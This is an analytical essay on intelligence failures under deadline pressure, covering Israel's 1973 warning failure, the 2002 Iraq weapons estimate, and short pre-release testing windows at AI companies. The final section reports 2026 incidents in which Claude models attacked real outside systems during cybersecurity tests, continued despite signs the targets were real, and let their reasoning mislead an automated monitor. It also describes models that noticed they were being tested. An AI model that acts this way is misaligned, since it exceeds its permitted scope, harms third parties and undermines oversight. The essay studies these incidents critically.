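Egypt hid its preparations for war inside a military exercise, and the Agranat Commission concluded that this had misled the Israeli army. On 4 October at least 93% of Egyptian officers did not know that they were about to go to war, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Israeli spies therefore could not learn of the attack from those officers.

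Deception explains why tanks and guns near the canal alarmed so few people, but it explains the evacuation of Soviet families from Syria much less well, because an Egyptian exercise gave the Soviets no reason to send them home. Zeira later testified that news of the evacuation had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it.

Bar-Joseph answers the deception argument by pointing out that people with similar evidence disagreed. Colonel Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the unit that intercepted communications, received much the same mixture of signals and noise as Zeira but reached a very different conclusion. Bar-Joseph makes this point in Jervis, Dahl and colleagues (2018), *Roundtable 10-15*, a collection of reviews and replies about one of his later books. The disagreement shows that Zeira could have drawn a different conclusion from the evidence. But any large organisation employs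 some people who expect the worst, and after a disaster people remember the ones who were right. To tell whether Ben-Porat judged better than Zeira, we would need to know how he judged the alarms that came to nothing.

In 1973 military intelligence alone was responsible for Israel's national estimates. The Agranat Commission put much of its faith in ending that monopoly, and wanted the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry to have their own analysts. Military intelligence also set up a devil's advocate office, which still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023. Oren points out that one commission member, Yigael Yadin, had recommended much the same reform of the agencies in 1963, ten years before the failure it was supposed to fix.

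The monopoly explains how the opinion of a few officers became the opinion of the state, but not why they held it. The monopoly was also incomplete. The Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes a discussion in which the head of the Mossad openly doubted Zeira's evaluation. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, took part in that discussion, so at least one minister had heard a senior intelligence chief disagree, even if he did not know how many junior officers did.

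An earlier false alarm may explain more of the failure than either deception or monopoly, because a sensible analyst trusts a source less after one. The head of the Mossad had warned of an attack in May 1973. Israel called up some of its reserves, and no attack came. According to Defense News, this let sceptics dismiss the more precise warnings that autumn as disinformation.

An invented example shows the limits of this excuse. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1% chance of war in the next fortnight, so the odds are 1 to 99. Troops then gather at the canal, which the analyst thinks is ten times as likely if war is coming as if it is not. The odds become 10 to 99, or a chance of about 9%, which can still honestly be called "low". Then the Soviet families leave. If that is also ten times as likely before a war, the odds become 100 to 99, or a chance of about 50%.

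The multiplication works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. Ten reports of tanks are little stronger as evidence than one if a single exercise explains them all, but the exercise did not explain the evacuation. Past experience can therefore justify a low estimate in late September much more easily than "lower than low" on 5 October. An analyst could still have defended the low estimate by supposing that the Soviets had quarrelled with their allies, and people with a favoured theory are often good at finding such explanations.

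Oren doubts that the estimate mattered as much as everyone assumed. He argues that the commission protected Meir and Dayan by presenting them as wholly dependent on military intelligence. On his account, they decided that acting on the warnings would be worse than waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and they trusted the army to repel an invasion easily. Dayan also feared that calling up the reserves would lead others to accuse Israel of aggression. If Oren is right, an estimate of "medium" instead of "low" might have changed very little. The need for closure would then help explain the bad estimate, but not most of the disaster.

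### A diagnosis made after the disaster

Nobody measured Zeira's need for closure. The questionnaire did not exist until the 1990s, and Kruglanski himself describes the analysis as a historical reconstruction. The reasoning can easily become circular if we infer from Zeira's ignoring dissent that he had a high need for closure, then use that need to explain why he ignored it.

Hindsight cannot have influenced Zeira's description of his ideal estimate, because he gave it to parliament before anyone knew that he was wrong. The description also concerns his general view of the job, not his handling of the October warnings. Colleagues' memories of his manner are weaker evidence, because those interviewed for the research knew that he had been wrong. If Egypt had called off its attack, some of them might have remembered the same impatience as steady nerves.

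Kruglanski accepts that freezing on a correct answer can be useful, so we can't judge whether Zeira was closed-minded by the outbreak of war. It would be fairer to ask whether he ignored evidence that should have made him reconsider, given what he knew at the time. His response to the Soviet evacuation is probably the best example of him ignoring such evidence.

Zeira's handling of a secret listening system is harder to interpret. Israel had apparently placed eavesdropping devices inside Egypt, and Zeira testified that he had regarded them as insurance in case his analysts were wrong. Researchers say he refused to switch them on until a few days before the war and then ran them for only a few hours, which Zeira denied. If so, he may have wanted no more information, or he may have thought war unlikely and not wanted to risk losing the devices. The reviewer Genevieve Lester adds that Zeira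 lied to political leaders about not using them. A need for closure, which Kruglanski says works outside awareness, would not explain a lie. Bar-Joseph has since moved towards another explanation. INSS's *Sudden Attack*, which discusses one of his later books, reports that he often traces failures of warning to conscious actions by intelligence chiefs.

Zeira may also have wanted one particular answer. Joshua Rovner, another reviewer in the roundtable, calls this "victory fever". Zeira had reassured the government before and had come to see himself as a defense against alarmism. On the morning of 6 October, the firmest answer available was that war would start that day, so someone who wanted only certainty could have had it by changing his mind. Freezing would explain why Zeira hesitated, but so would pride, and the surviving evidence is not enough to distinguish between them.

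The roundtable is about *Intelligence Success and Failure*, which Bar-Joseph published with the political scientist Rose McDermott in 2017. In his introduction, Robert Jervis explains that scholars who study only failures can't tell whether a supposed cause, such as a decisive intelligence chief, was equally common among successes. Bar-Joseph and McDermott therefore paired each surprise with a later judgement in the same war. For Israel, they chose 12 October, when the Mossad told its chief, during a meeting with Meir, that Egypt was preparing a new offensive. Israel dropped its plans to seek a ceasefire, prepared for the attack and defeated it.

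The comparison is an improvement, but it does not isolate the effect of personality. The reviewer Jeffrey Friedman observes that it is easier to dismiss signs of an attack in peacetime than during a war. He also notes that the Israelis sought advice from outside Meir's inner circle and listened to intelligence officers who disagreed with Zeira. Zeira was still in his post, and his personality had presumably not changed in six days. Israel did better because other people could bypass him, which suggests that his monopoly on intelligence advice had mattered at least as much as his personality.

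Rovner also asks what evidence could prove the theory wrong. In the book, Stalin's vanity and closed mind help to explain why he ignored signs of the German invasion in June 1941. Months later he listened to intelligence before the Battle of Moscow, which the book attributes to his new fear of making another mistake. Rovner notes that if Stalin had failed again, his vanity would have explained that too. Zeira's need for closure is a plausible part of what happened in 1973, but it has not been confirmed as a cause.

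### When "low" means "no"

Zeira openly stated the demand for a clear estimate, which makes it easier to document than anyone's personality. Its effect shows in how the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, understood the word "low". In testimony quoted by Ynetnews, he said that in their terminology "slim chances" meant that something would not happen. Elazar agreed that the probability of war was low, but he thought it was the highest since 1967. Listeners would have learned from Elazar's version that something had changed, but could take Zeira's to mean that there was nothing to do.

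A deadline makes analysts stop looking for evidence, but a demand for clarity can do harm even when they have all the time they want, because it affects what they leave out of the report. Another month would not have helped Israel's analysts much if they had still felt obliged to remove their doubts at the end of it. It might even have hurt, since each quiet month seemed to confirm the conception.

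A clear account of the reasoning would have helped Elazar more than a clear answer. Military intelligence could have written that war was unlikely because Egypt lacked long-range aircraft, but that this reasoning would fail if Sadat were willing to settle for capturing a strip of desert. A busy general could have understood both points, and they would have given him a question to ask when the next warning arrived.

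Zeira was right that a chief of staff must make clear decisions, but those decisions don't require an equally clear estimate. In May, Israel had called up some of its reserves without being sure that war was coming. The same distinction matters to an AI assessor whose form allows only a yes or a no. Two more weeks of testing might make a "no" more likely to be correct, but the executives reading it still couldn't tell whether the model was far below the threshold or just short of it.

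## The 2002 Iraq weapons estimate: a short deadline and lost caveats

In September 2002, Congress was about to debate going to war with Iraq, and American intelligence agencies had to say clearly and quickly whether Saddam Hussein's government had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Several senators wanted one agreed document, which the agencies finished in under three weeks. The agencies concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them thought it was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

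After the invasion of March 2003, American investigators found no biological weapons stocks, no substantial chemical weapons stocks and no evidence that Iraq had tried to revive its nuclear programme after 1991, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*. The commission, which President Bush had set up under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, told him in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, the Arms Control Association reported.

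### Nineteen days

A National Intelligence Estimate is the American intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a question. Senior officers at the National Intelligence Council manage the drafting, and an agency that disagrees can argue its case or record a dissent. On 9 September, Senator Richard Durbin asked for an estimate on Iraq, and Senators Bob Graham, Dianne Feinstein and Carl Levin wrote similar letters over the next eight days. The officer in charge had his instructions by the morning of 12 September. He circulated a draft on 23 September, met with the agencies' analysts all day on the 25th and circulated a second draft on the 26th. The heads of the agencies approved the estimate on 1 October, and the council printed it that day.

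These dates come from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). The council's vice-chairman told the committee's staff that estimates typically took three to six months and that 60 days would be very fast. But the council's own guidelines allowed a "fast track" of two to three weeks, and officials had drafted one estimate in about half an hour during the 1956 Suez crisis. The vice-chairman said that the CIA and the committee had agreed on the 1 October deadline, though neither had any record of the agreement.

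To save time, the officers built the text from existing papers and skipped the usual review by outside experts. The vice-chairman thought nobody held a different view, so these experts would only have been an "amen chorus". He was wrong about one important question, on which the government's own nuclear experts had disagreed with the CIA for 17 months.

In the estimate's opening summary, called the key judgements, the drafters made claims about Iraq's existing weapons and warned that it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. They had "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes and that the agencies were failing to detect parts of them. So they treated the gaps in their evidence as a sign that Iraq was hiding more.

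### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 the agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of a very strong aluminium alloy. Such tubes can serve as the spinning part of a centrifuge, which enriches uranium for nuclear bombs. On 10 April the CIA reported that the tubes had little other use. The next day, the Department of Energy replied that the tubes were probably for something else, because they were half the diameter of the centrifuge Iraq had tested in 1990. By 9 May the department had identified rockets as a likely use. Iraq had long made 81-millimetre rockets from similar tubes, and had 66,737 of those tubes in 1996.

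The CIA kept to its view. In July 2001 it reported that the tubes matched a 1950s centrifuge design, although they were more than twice as long as the tubes in that design and had walls more than three times as thick. Over the next year it produced at least nine more assessments that added nothing to the case, most of them for senior policymakers only. It also ran tests of how well the tubes would spin and did not invite the Department of Energy. "We were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove," one CIA analyst told the Senate committee's staff. In September 2002, the CIA gave a team of contractors a stack of its own material, and they endorsed its conclusion a day later.

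One of the CIA's better arguments was that Iraq wanted the tubes made more precisely than rockets seemed to require. In January 2003 the agency finally consulted rocket engineers at the Defense Department, who said the tubes were perfectly usable for rockets. One of them later told Senate staff that inexperienced engineers tend to ask for too much precision. International inspectors in Iraq found that an engineer who had to improve the rockets without changing the design much had tightened the tubes' specifications because he already had all the other parts.

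The WMD Commission concluded that analysts had asked whether the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges and had largely ignored evidence that they suited rockets better. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story, and by then almost nothing could have proved them wrong.

The CIA adopted an answer soon after the first detailed reports and held on to it. This fits Kruglanski's theory better than the Israeli case of 1973, where it was hard to find anyone seizing on an early answer. But the CIA adopted its answer well over a year before anybody set a deadline. It also had a more ordinary reason to suspect the worst, because after the 1991 Gulf War it had discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than it had thought.

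### One defector and what analysts built on him

The main evidence on biological weapons came from an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball. He told a foreign intelligence service that he had worked on seven mobile plants for making biological agents. American agencies received 112 reports from his interviews but had no direct access to him. The only American intelligence official who met him before the war, a Defense Department specialist advising the CIA, found him badly hung over.

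In December 2000, American analysts described this as credible reporting from a single source and said they could not confirm that Iraq had made biological agents. In October 2002 they cited multiple sources and wrote that Iraq "has transportable facilities". The additional sources were weak. One was a defector who had described mobile research laboratories, not production plants, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator. Another had supplied a single report. There were also two undated handwritten notes, which analysts took to show that Iraq had once considered the idea. Satellite pictures showed buildings where Curveball had said the plants were, but no plants. A State Department analyst told the Senate committee's staff that, without Curveball, analysts could honestly say only that Iraq had a motive for such a programme and was trying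 to buy parts for it.

The drafters then relied mainly on the mobile plants to conclude that all key aspects of Iraq's biological programme were active, and that most were larger than before the Gulf War. The committee used the term "layering" for building a judgement on earlier judgements without carrying their uncertainty forward. It found another example in the section on chemical weapons. Analysts had seen a tanker truck at an ammunition depot. Iraq had once used trucks of that type around chemical weapons, so the analysts inferred that it might be moving such weapons. They concluded, largely from this, that Iraq had started making chemical weapons again and had a stockpile of up to 500 tons. A State Department analyst pointed out that the truck could also carry water for putting out fires.

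Some invented numbers show what gets lost. Suppose the truck means a 60% chance that Iraq is moving chemical weapons. If it is moving them, there is a 60% chance that it has resumed production, and if it is not, a 10% chance. The chance of new production is then

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 40%.

An analyst who treats the movement as established will put the chance that production has resumed at 60%. A colleague who reads that production has "probably" resumed may drop the doubt altogether when basing the next judgement on it. AI assessors could make the same mistake if they ruled out a danger in each new model mainly because they had ruled it out in the last one.

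On 4 February 2003, the specialist who had met Curveball emailed his worries about him to a CIA manager. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, was due to present the case against Iraq to the United Nations the next day and was trying to remove doubtful material from his speech. The WMD Commission found that the doubts about Curveball, who turned out to be a fabricator, never reached Powell.

### Where the doubts went

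The first page of the classified estimate left out some doubts that were in the body. The key judgements included the sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons", but the main text had no equally unqualified statement. Several analysts later told the Senate committee's staff that the sentence should have begun with "we judge". One of them, from the State Department, noted that many readers never get past the key judgements.

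The disagreements about nuclear weapons were easier to find. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research argued that the evidence did not make a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and both it and the Department of Energy explained their views of the tubes at length. But the phrase "most agencies" made the dissenters look more isolated than they were. Of the four agencies that analysed all the available evidence, two thought the tubes were for centrifuges and two did not. The majority depended on two more agencies that mainly collected satellite images and intercepted messages. No agency dissented from the sections on chemical and biological weapons.

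On 4 October the government published a shorter paper for the public, with many of the doubts removed.

| Subject | Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological agents | "We judge that Iraq has some" | Iraq has some, for use "potentially against the U.S. Homeland" |
| Chemical stocks | "Little specific information", but probably 100 to 500 tons | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
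| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies say centrifuges; the Department of Energy disagrees | Most specialists say centrifuges; "some" disagree |
| Nuclear weapon this decade | Probable if nobody stops Iraq; the State Department disagrees | Probable if nobody stops Iraq |
| Drones | Probably for biological attack; the Air Force disagrees | Most analysts say probably for biological attack |

One of these changes, the removal of "we judge" and "we assess", had a trivial cause. Work on the public paper had begun in May, before anyone had decided whose name would be on it, so the officer in charge told the drafter to avoid "we". When his staff later took the key judgements from the classified estimate, they cut those phrases and left bare statements of fact. He told the Senate committee's staff that he had thought of this as a matter of style. The mistake was avoidable, since a similar public paper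 in 1998 had used "we" only once and had still expressed doubt with words such as "probably".

Officials also said they left the Department of Energy unnamed because publishing its view could have given Iraq a plausible cover story. But Iraq had told inspectors in 1996 that its tubes were for rockets.

The public could not compare the two versions before the war. The White House did not release an extract of the classified estimate until July 2003, according to the National Security Archive, which collects declassified documents. Some readers with security clearances also received incomplete information. In December 2002, the CIA sent the president a "U.S. analysis" of Iraq's latest weapons declaration that omitted the objections of both the State Department and the Department of Energy.

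### What the deadline changed

The Senate committee concluded that more time might have corrected some minor inaccuracies but that the rush had caused none of the estimate's fundamental flaws. Committee members had asked for the estimate at short notice, so the committee was not a neutral judge. Still, the chronology mostly supports its conclusion. The CIA had reached its view on the tubes in 2001, and Curveball had been providing information since 2000. Most of the analysts also said that more time would have changed the wording but not their main conclusions.

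But the wording mattered a good deal, and with another month the analysts might well have reached the same false conclusions and stated them with less certainty. An analyst at the Department of Energy said that estimates normally involved several meetings and "a little bit of blood on the floor". One CIA analyst regretted that nobody had qualified the claim that Iraq was vigorously seeking uranium in Africa, and thought the pace was partly responsible. Another disagreed with the statement that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to make weapons, although the word had been in the draft she could review. A State Department analyst doubted the claim about drones but had not joined the Air Force's dissent, and he blamed "the speed of the process" for this.

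### What the inquiries blamed

The Senate committee mainly blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active weapons programmes. It found that this "group think", as it called it, led analysts to read ambiguous evidence as proof and to overlook contrary evidence. Agencies had procedures for challenging such assumptions but did not use them. The committee also blamed layering, managers who failed to question their staff, and the failure to tell policymakers how uncertain the judgements were. In a speech to her staff in February 2004, the CIA's head of analysis had warned of "the danger of inherited assumptions".

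The WMD Commission was less critical of the initial assumption. It thought it reasonable to suspect hidden weapons, given Iraq's history of deceiving inspectors. But it objected that this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", after which analysts wanted proof that Iraq did *not* have weapons. The commission thought analysts should have been "less wrong" and, more importantly, more candid about what they did not know.

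Britain's inquiry, led by the former cabinet secretary Lord Butler, reported in July 2004. It examined British intelligence and the dossier on Iraq's weapons that Tony Blair's government had published in September 2002. Butler found that the dossier put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear and left out the analysts' warnings about its limits. He also thought analysts who had underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before 1991 had become prone to overestimating them, so that worst-case estimates could lose their qualifications and become the accepted view.

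All three inquiries criticised the loss of caveats, and American agencies later adopted formal standards for stating confidence. It is harder to judge whether careful analysts would have reached a different answer.

### Jervis's objection

Robert Jervis argued in 2006 that better methods probably would not have led the analysts to the right answer. In his view, the inquiries assumed too readily that a wrong answer must have come from bad methods. Saddam Hussein had used chemical weapons, had hidden his programmes before and was still obstructing inspectors, even though this did his country great harm. Jervis thought it was more plausible that Saddam had something to hide than that he had disarmed and was behaving as if he had not. He agreed that the analysts had made serious mistakes, but thought better methods would mainly have made them less certain.

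Jervis's argument is convincing for chemical and biological weapons, on which no agency dissented. It is less convincing for the tubes, because the Department of Energy looked at the same evidence with more expertise and got the right answer within a month. But his argument still has some force there, because the department wrongly believed, for reasons other than the tubes, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

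Less certainty could still have mattered a lot once new evidence arrived. Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no sign of active weapons programmes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this result was three times as likely if Iraq had no weapons as if it had them. An analyst who had been 95% sure that Iraq was armed should then have been about 86% sure, and could reasonably have kept the same conclusion. An analyst who had been 70% sure should have dropped to about 44%, and would have had to tell the president that Iraq was more likely unarmed than armed. In fact, many analysts dismissed the inspectors' results, partly because they thought Iraq was fooling the inspectors.

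### Any answer, or one answer

People still disagree about whether politicians pressed the agencies for a particular answer. The senators who requested the estimate seem to have wanted a firm answer, whatever it was. Durbin asked for a "coordinated, consensus document", and three of the four senators later voted against authorising the war, so they had little reason to want a finding that Iraq was dangerous.

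The Bush administration had already announced its answer. On 26 August Vice President Dick Cheney said "we know" Saddam Hussein had resumed his efforts to get nuclear weapons. On 8 September the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, said the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs". The director of central intelligence, George Tenet, later testified that when she said this, he had not yet heard that his agencies disagreed about the tubes.

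The Senate committee found no evidence that officials had pressured analysts to change their judgements about Iraq's weapons, and the WMD Commission also found no evidence of political pressure. None of the analysts the committee questioned reported such pressure, and several described Cheney's visits to the CIA as attempts to learn what they knew. Their denials deserve some weight, but the committee's chairman asked many of them about pressure at a hearing attended by senior intelligence officials. An analyst could also have yielded to pressure without noticing, and honestly denied it.

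Three Democrats on the committee, John Rockefeller, Levin and Durbin, disagreed with its conclusion. They did not think it was a coincidence that the errors "all broke in one direction" after months of alarming public statements. But a shared false assumption would also push errors in one direction, and the agencies had started raising their estimates of Iraq's biological programme before Bush took office. Jervis added that intelligence services in countries that opposed the war had made much the same mistake.

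The three senators had stronger evidence about a separate question, whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA who reviewed its work on Iraq, said that officials had repeatedly asked for the same papers. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation described the "hammering" as harder than any he had seen in 32 years there. Pentagon officials came to a meeting of analysts to object to a draft. This looks like pressure for a particular answer, since officials kept asking when they did not like the results. The analysts made some changes but did not give the officials the conclusion they wanted.

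The CIA's head of analysis did not remember such repeated questioning about weapons, though Kerr recalled heavy questioning on both subjects. If her memory was right, officials may simply have liked what they were hearing about weapons and had no reason to ask again. Nobody knows how they would have treated an estimate that Iraq had probably disarmed.

This uncertainty affects what reformers should do. The commission recommended that policymakers push the agencies harder, but the Carnegie Endowment's *You Can't Handle the Truth* (2005) objected that too much pushing by the White House might have been the original problem. Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* reported that the Senate committee finished the rest of its investigation in 2008 and concluded that the intelligence then available did not support several of the administration's specific claims about Iraq's weapons.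 Officials had therefore exaggerated the findings of an estimate that was already too certain.

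## Release dates and short testing windows at AI companies

An AI company chooses its own release dates, and its assessors face a new deadline with each model, which in 2026 could mean every month or two. The agencies that prepared the Iraq estimate had to meet Congress's deadline only once.

### Where the time goes

Testers must wait until a model is nearly finished to do much of their work, because its abilities may change in the last weeks of training. Companies also test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved earlier in training. This leaves more time, but the results may not apply to the version customers get.

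Suppose a nearly finished model reaches the testers 21 days before release. Running the standard tests takes six days, reading the results takes five, and writing the report and getting it approved takes another six. That leaves four days to look into anything odd. If a delay in training makes the model arrive three days late and the release date doesn't change, the testers have only one day to investigate, though the report still includes every standard test.

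Some work can't be done in a few weeks. If a model gets full marks on a benchmark, somebody has to write a harder one. Trials that compare people working with and without the model's help require volunteers and a separate schedule. Outside testers also have to learn how to get the best out of an unfamiliar model, because a low score may only mean that they gave it poor instructions.

The people who test a model usually can't move its release date. At OpenAI, the company's leadership sets the date. Outside testers have even less power, and if they run out of time they can only report less or decline to report.

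### From six months to a few days

In May 2024 OpenAI released GPT-4o, one of the first models to go through the company's new tests for catastrophic risks. The Washington Post (2024), in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that safety staff felt pressured to finish those tests in a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. One person on the team said the week was enough to complete the tests, but that the team was rethinking its approach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged the launch had been stressful.

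*Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (Wall Street Journal, 2024) gave a harsher account. Its sources said that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to double-check their results, and that a later analysis found the model too persuasive for OpenAI's standards. The system card OpenAI published that August rated persuasion as "medium", which the company's rules allowed. The sources and the company disagree about the result, but OpenAI employees agreed that the schedule was tight.

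The party didn't change any test result. But it did tell the testers which result their colleagues expected.

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, April 2025) reported that OpenAI's staff and outside testers now had days for work that had once taken months. Testers had spent six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A former employee objected to OpenAI testing checkpoints instead of the models it released. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, that the checkpoints were basically identical to the final models, and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

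OpenAI had a point about automation. A shorter testing window needn't mean a worse assessment if a computer can do in an afternoon what used to take two weeks. But automation mainly speeds up tests that somebody has already thought of, so it would help less with a danger that testers discover only after two months of experimenting.

By August 2026 OpenAI was taking longer over at least one question, spending 25 days determining whether Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It released the model two days after announcing its answer, so outsiders had very little time to examine the finding before the release.

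### A tester that declined to answer

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. In the system card, Anthropic acknowledged that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model to fix the software for its own evaluations and to analyse the results. The company also warned that this could let a model with bad aims interfere with the tests meant to reveal them.

Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests whether models deceive or scheme against their developers, received early versions of Opus 4.6 in late January. In preliminary tests, the model often remarked that somebody seemed to be testing it. A model that knows this may behave better, so good behaviour was weak evidence about its alignment, meaning how far its aims and conduct match what its developers intend. Apollo thought it would need substantial further experiments to learn much, and these would take a long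 time to design. It decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this and told readers not to treat Apollo's work as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that outside testers were getting only days to test the model, and that most of the system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff for one of the capability thresholds. Mowshowitz still thought the company was right to release the model, but he thought its assessment process was breaking down and doubted it would reliably produce the right answer for Opus 5.

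Apollo gave an answer that the yes-or-no form in the opening example doesn't allow. This was probably easier for an outside organisation than it would have been for an employee of the AI company, because Apollo's reputation depends on its findings being reliable and nobody there had to sign off the release. Apollo also avoided the mistake of the Iraq analysts, who turned thin evidence into a confident statement when asked for one.

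But Apollo's decision not to give a finding had no visible effect on the release date. Under Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities, a question the company can't answer in time can lead to stricter protections, as it did for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Apollo's unanswered question led to nothing comparable. If a release goes ahead with or without a finding, an outside tester can honestly report that it lacked time, but doing so won't get it more time.

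### Anthropic's first explanation

In January 2026, shortly before that release, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' computer systems during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, and nobody at Anthropic noticed for more than six months.

The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to find information hidden on a practice network. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment, which was built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left it connected. From April onwards, the same kind of fault led to three more incidents involving other Claude models.

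Anthropic looked for such incidents only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that some of its models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic staff began their review on 23 July, stopped all cyber evaluations that day and identified three incidents on 24 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after the review began.

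The review covered 141,006 test runs. If a person had spent just ten minutes on each, the reading would have taken

141,006 × 10 ÷ 60 ≈ 23,500 hours,

or nearly 12 years of full-time work. Anthropic used AI agents to search the records instead. That was a reasonable choice with so much material, but the agents missed a group of transcripts from tests that had also had internet access.

Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", where a harness is the software that runs a model through a test. Its main evidence was that the models, in what they wrote while working, had repeatedly described the systems they were attacking as part of a simulation. Anthropic concluded that they believed this. It was somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped when it realised its target was real. But it warned that three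 isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison, and promised to update its account if details changed.

On 10 August, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, and 21 other House members sent Anthropic 17 questions and asked for answers within two weeks. Anthropic's own earlier research had found that models' written reasoning often leaves out what drives their behaviour, so in one question the members asked whether the company had any evidence beyond the transcripts and, if not, why the transcripts were strong enough to support its conclusion. Anyone could have raised this objection on 30 July with the information then available.

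### How the explanation changed

Anthropic first publicly revised its account on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company still thought its misleading instructions had contributed, and said its investigation wasn't finished.

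The fuller assessment followed on 9 September. Anthropic had restarted the models from various points in the original runs, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems only because it thought they were simulated, clearer signs that they were real should have made it stop. These signs mostly didn't stop it, although unambiguous evidence did. Anthropic also found weak evidence in the model's internal activity that its statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state.

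The same method cast doubt on the reassuring part of the July account, in which the newest model decided to stop its attack. The model continued the attack in most of Anthropic's reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Reading a single run more carefully could not have revealed this.

Anthropic conceded that its July description of the models' beliefs had relied too heavily on the models' own statements. It said that wanting to disclose the incidents promptly had limited its first analysis. One of its automated monitors had a similar weakness. When tested on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half.

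The list of incidents also grew. In August, Anthropic staff gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, came across the group of transcripts that the July search had missed, scanned it and found the January incident. On 2 September Casar, apparently unaware of this, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether it could now say that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic disclosed the January incident, the fourth, a week later.

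By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search provided, but it relies on the first scan to pick out the right transcripts and on Claude to judge the conduct of other Claude models.

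Anthropic had also given Congress the operational explanation in a letter, calling the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included the letter in a list of criticisms that October and noted that the company had later walked it back. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), chief executive Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better and took responsibility.

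Anthropic had good reasons to disclose quickly. The two organisations it managed to reach at first had not noticed the break-ins, and other AI companies needed to check their own tests. But those reasons applied much more to the facts of the incidents than to their cause. In John Tukey's terms, Anthropic had to make a decision that week and chose to announce a conclusion as well. It could have published the facts on 30 July and written that it didn't yet know why the models had behaved as they did.

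Anthropic appears to have seized on an early answer, and its own explanation blames haste. The answer was also the more comfortable one, since a misconfigured network is easier to fix than a model's tendency to rationalize. The company would have published the same post whether it wanted any answer or this one in particular. There is less sign of freezing, because Anthropic kept investigating and published evidence against itself within six weeks. It also agreed to give METR eight weeks for an independent investigation, with the option of more, whereas outside testers got only days before the release of Opus 4.6.

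More time before release might not have prevented the mistake. Anthropic said that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets. Another month of the same audits could have produced the same reassuring results. Time to read the transcripts that the tests had already generated might have helped. Until the summer, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews after the fact, on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts.

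### The release that OpenAI gave up

Companies sometimes abandon a planned release date. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but shelved it. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, quoted the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI later wrote, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

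The model was weeks from launch when the company stopped the release because of test results. This is strong evidence that AI companies do not always put release dates first.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is weaker evidence that short testing windows are harmless, because the model apparently failed tests that OpenAI had time to run. A failed test gives executives something definite to act on, and Apollo had nothing so definite to offer about Opus 4.6. A company could sincerely intend to cancel releases after bad results and still release models whose problems would have taken another month to find.

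The circumstances probably also helped. OpenAI had released Astra only on 3 September, so it already had a powerful new model on sale, and its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The summer's incidents had also made another failure more embarrassing, which would lower the need for closure according to Kruglanski's theory. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have made the same choice if a rival had been ahead and it had had nothing else to sell.

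### What waiting costs, and what it buys

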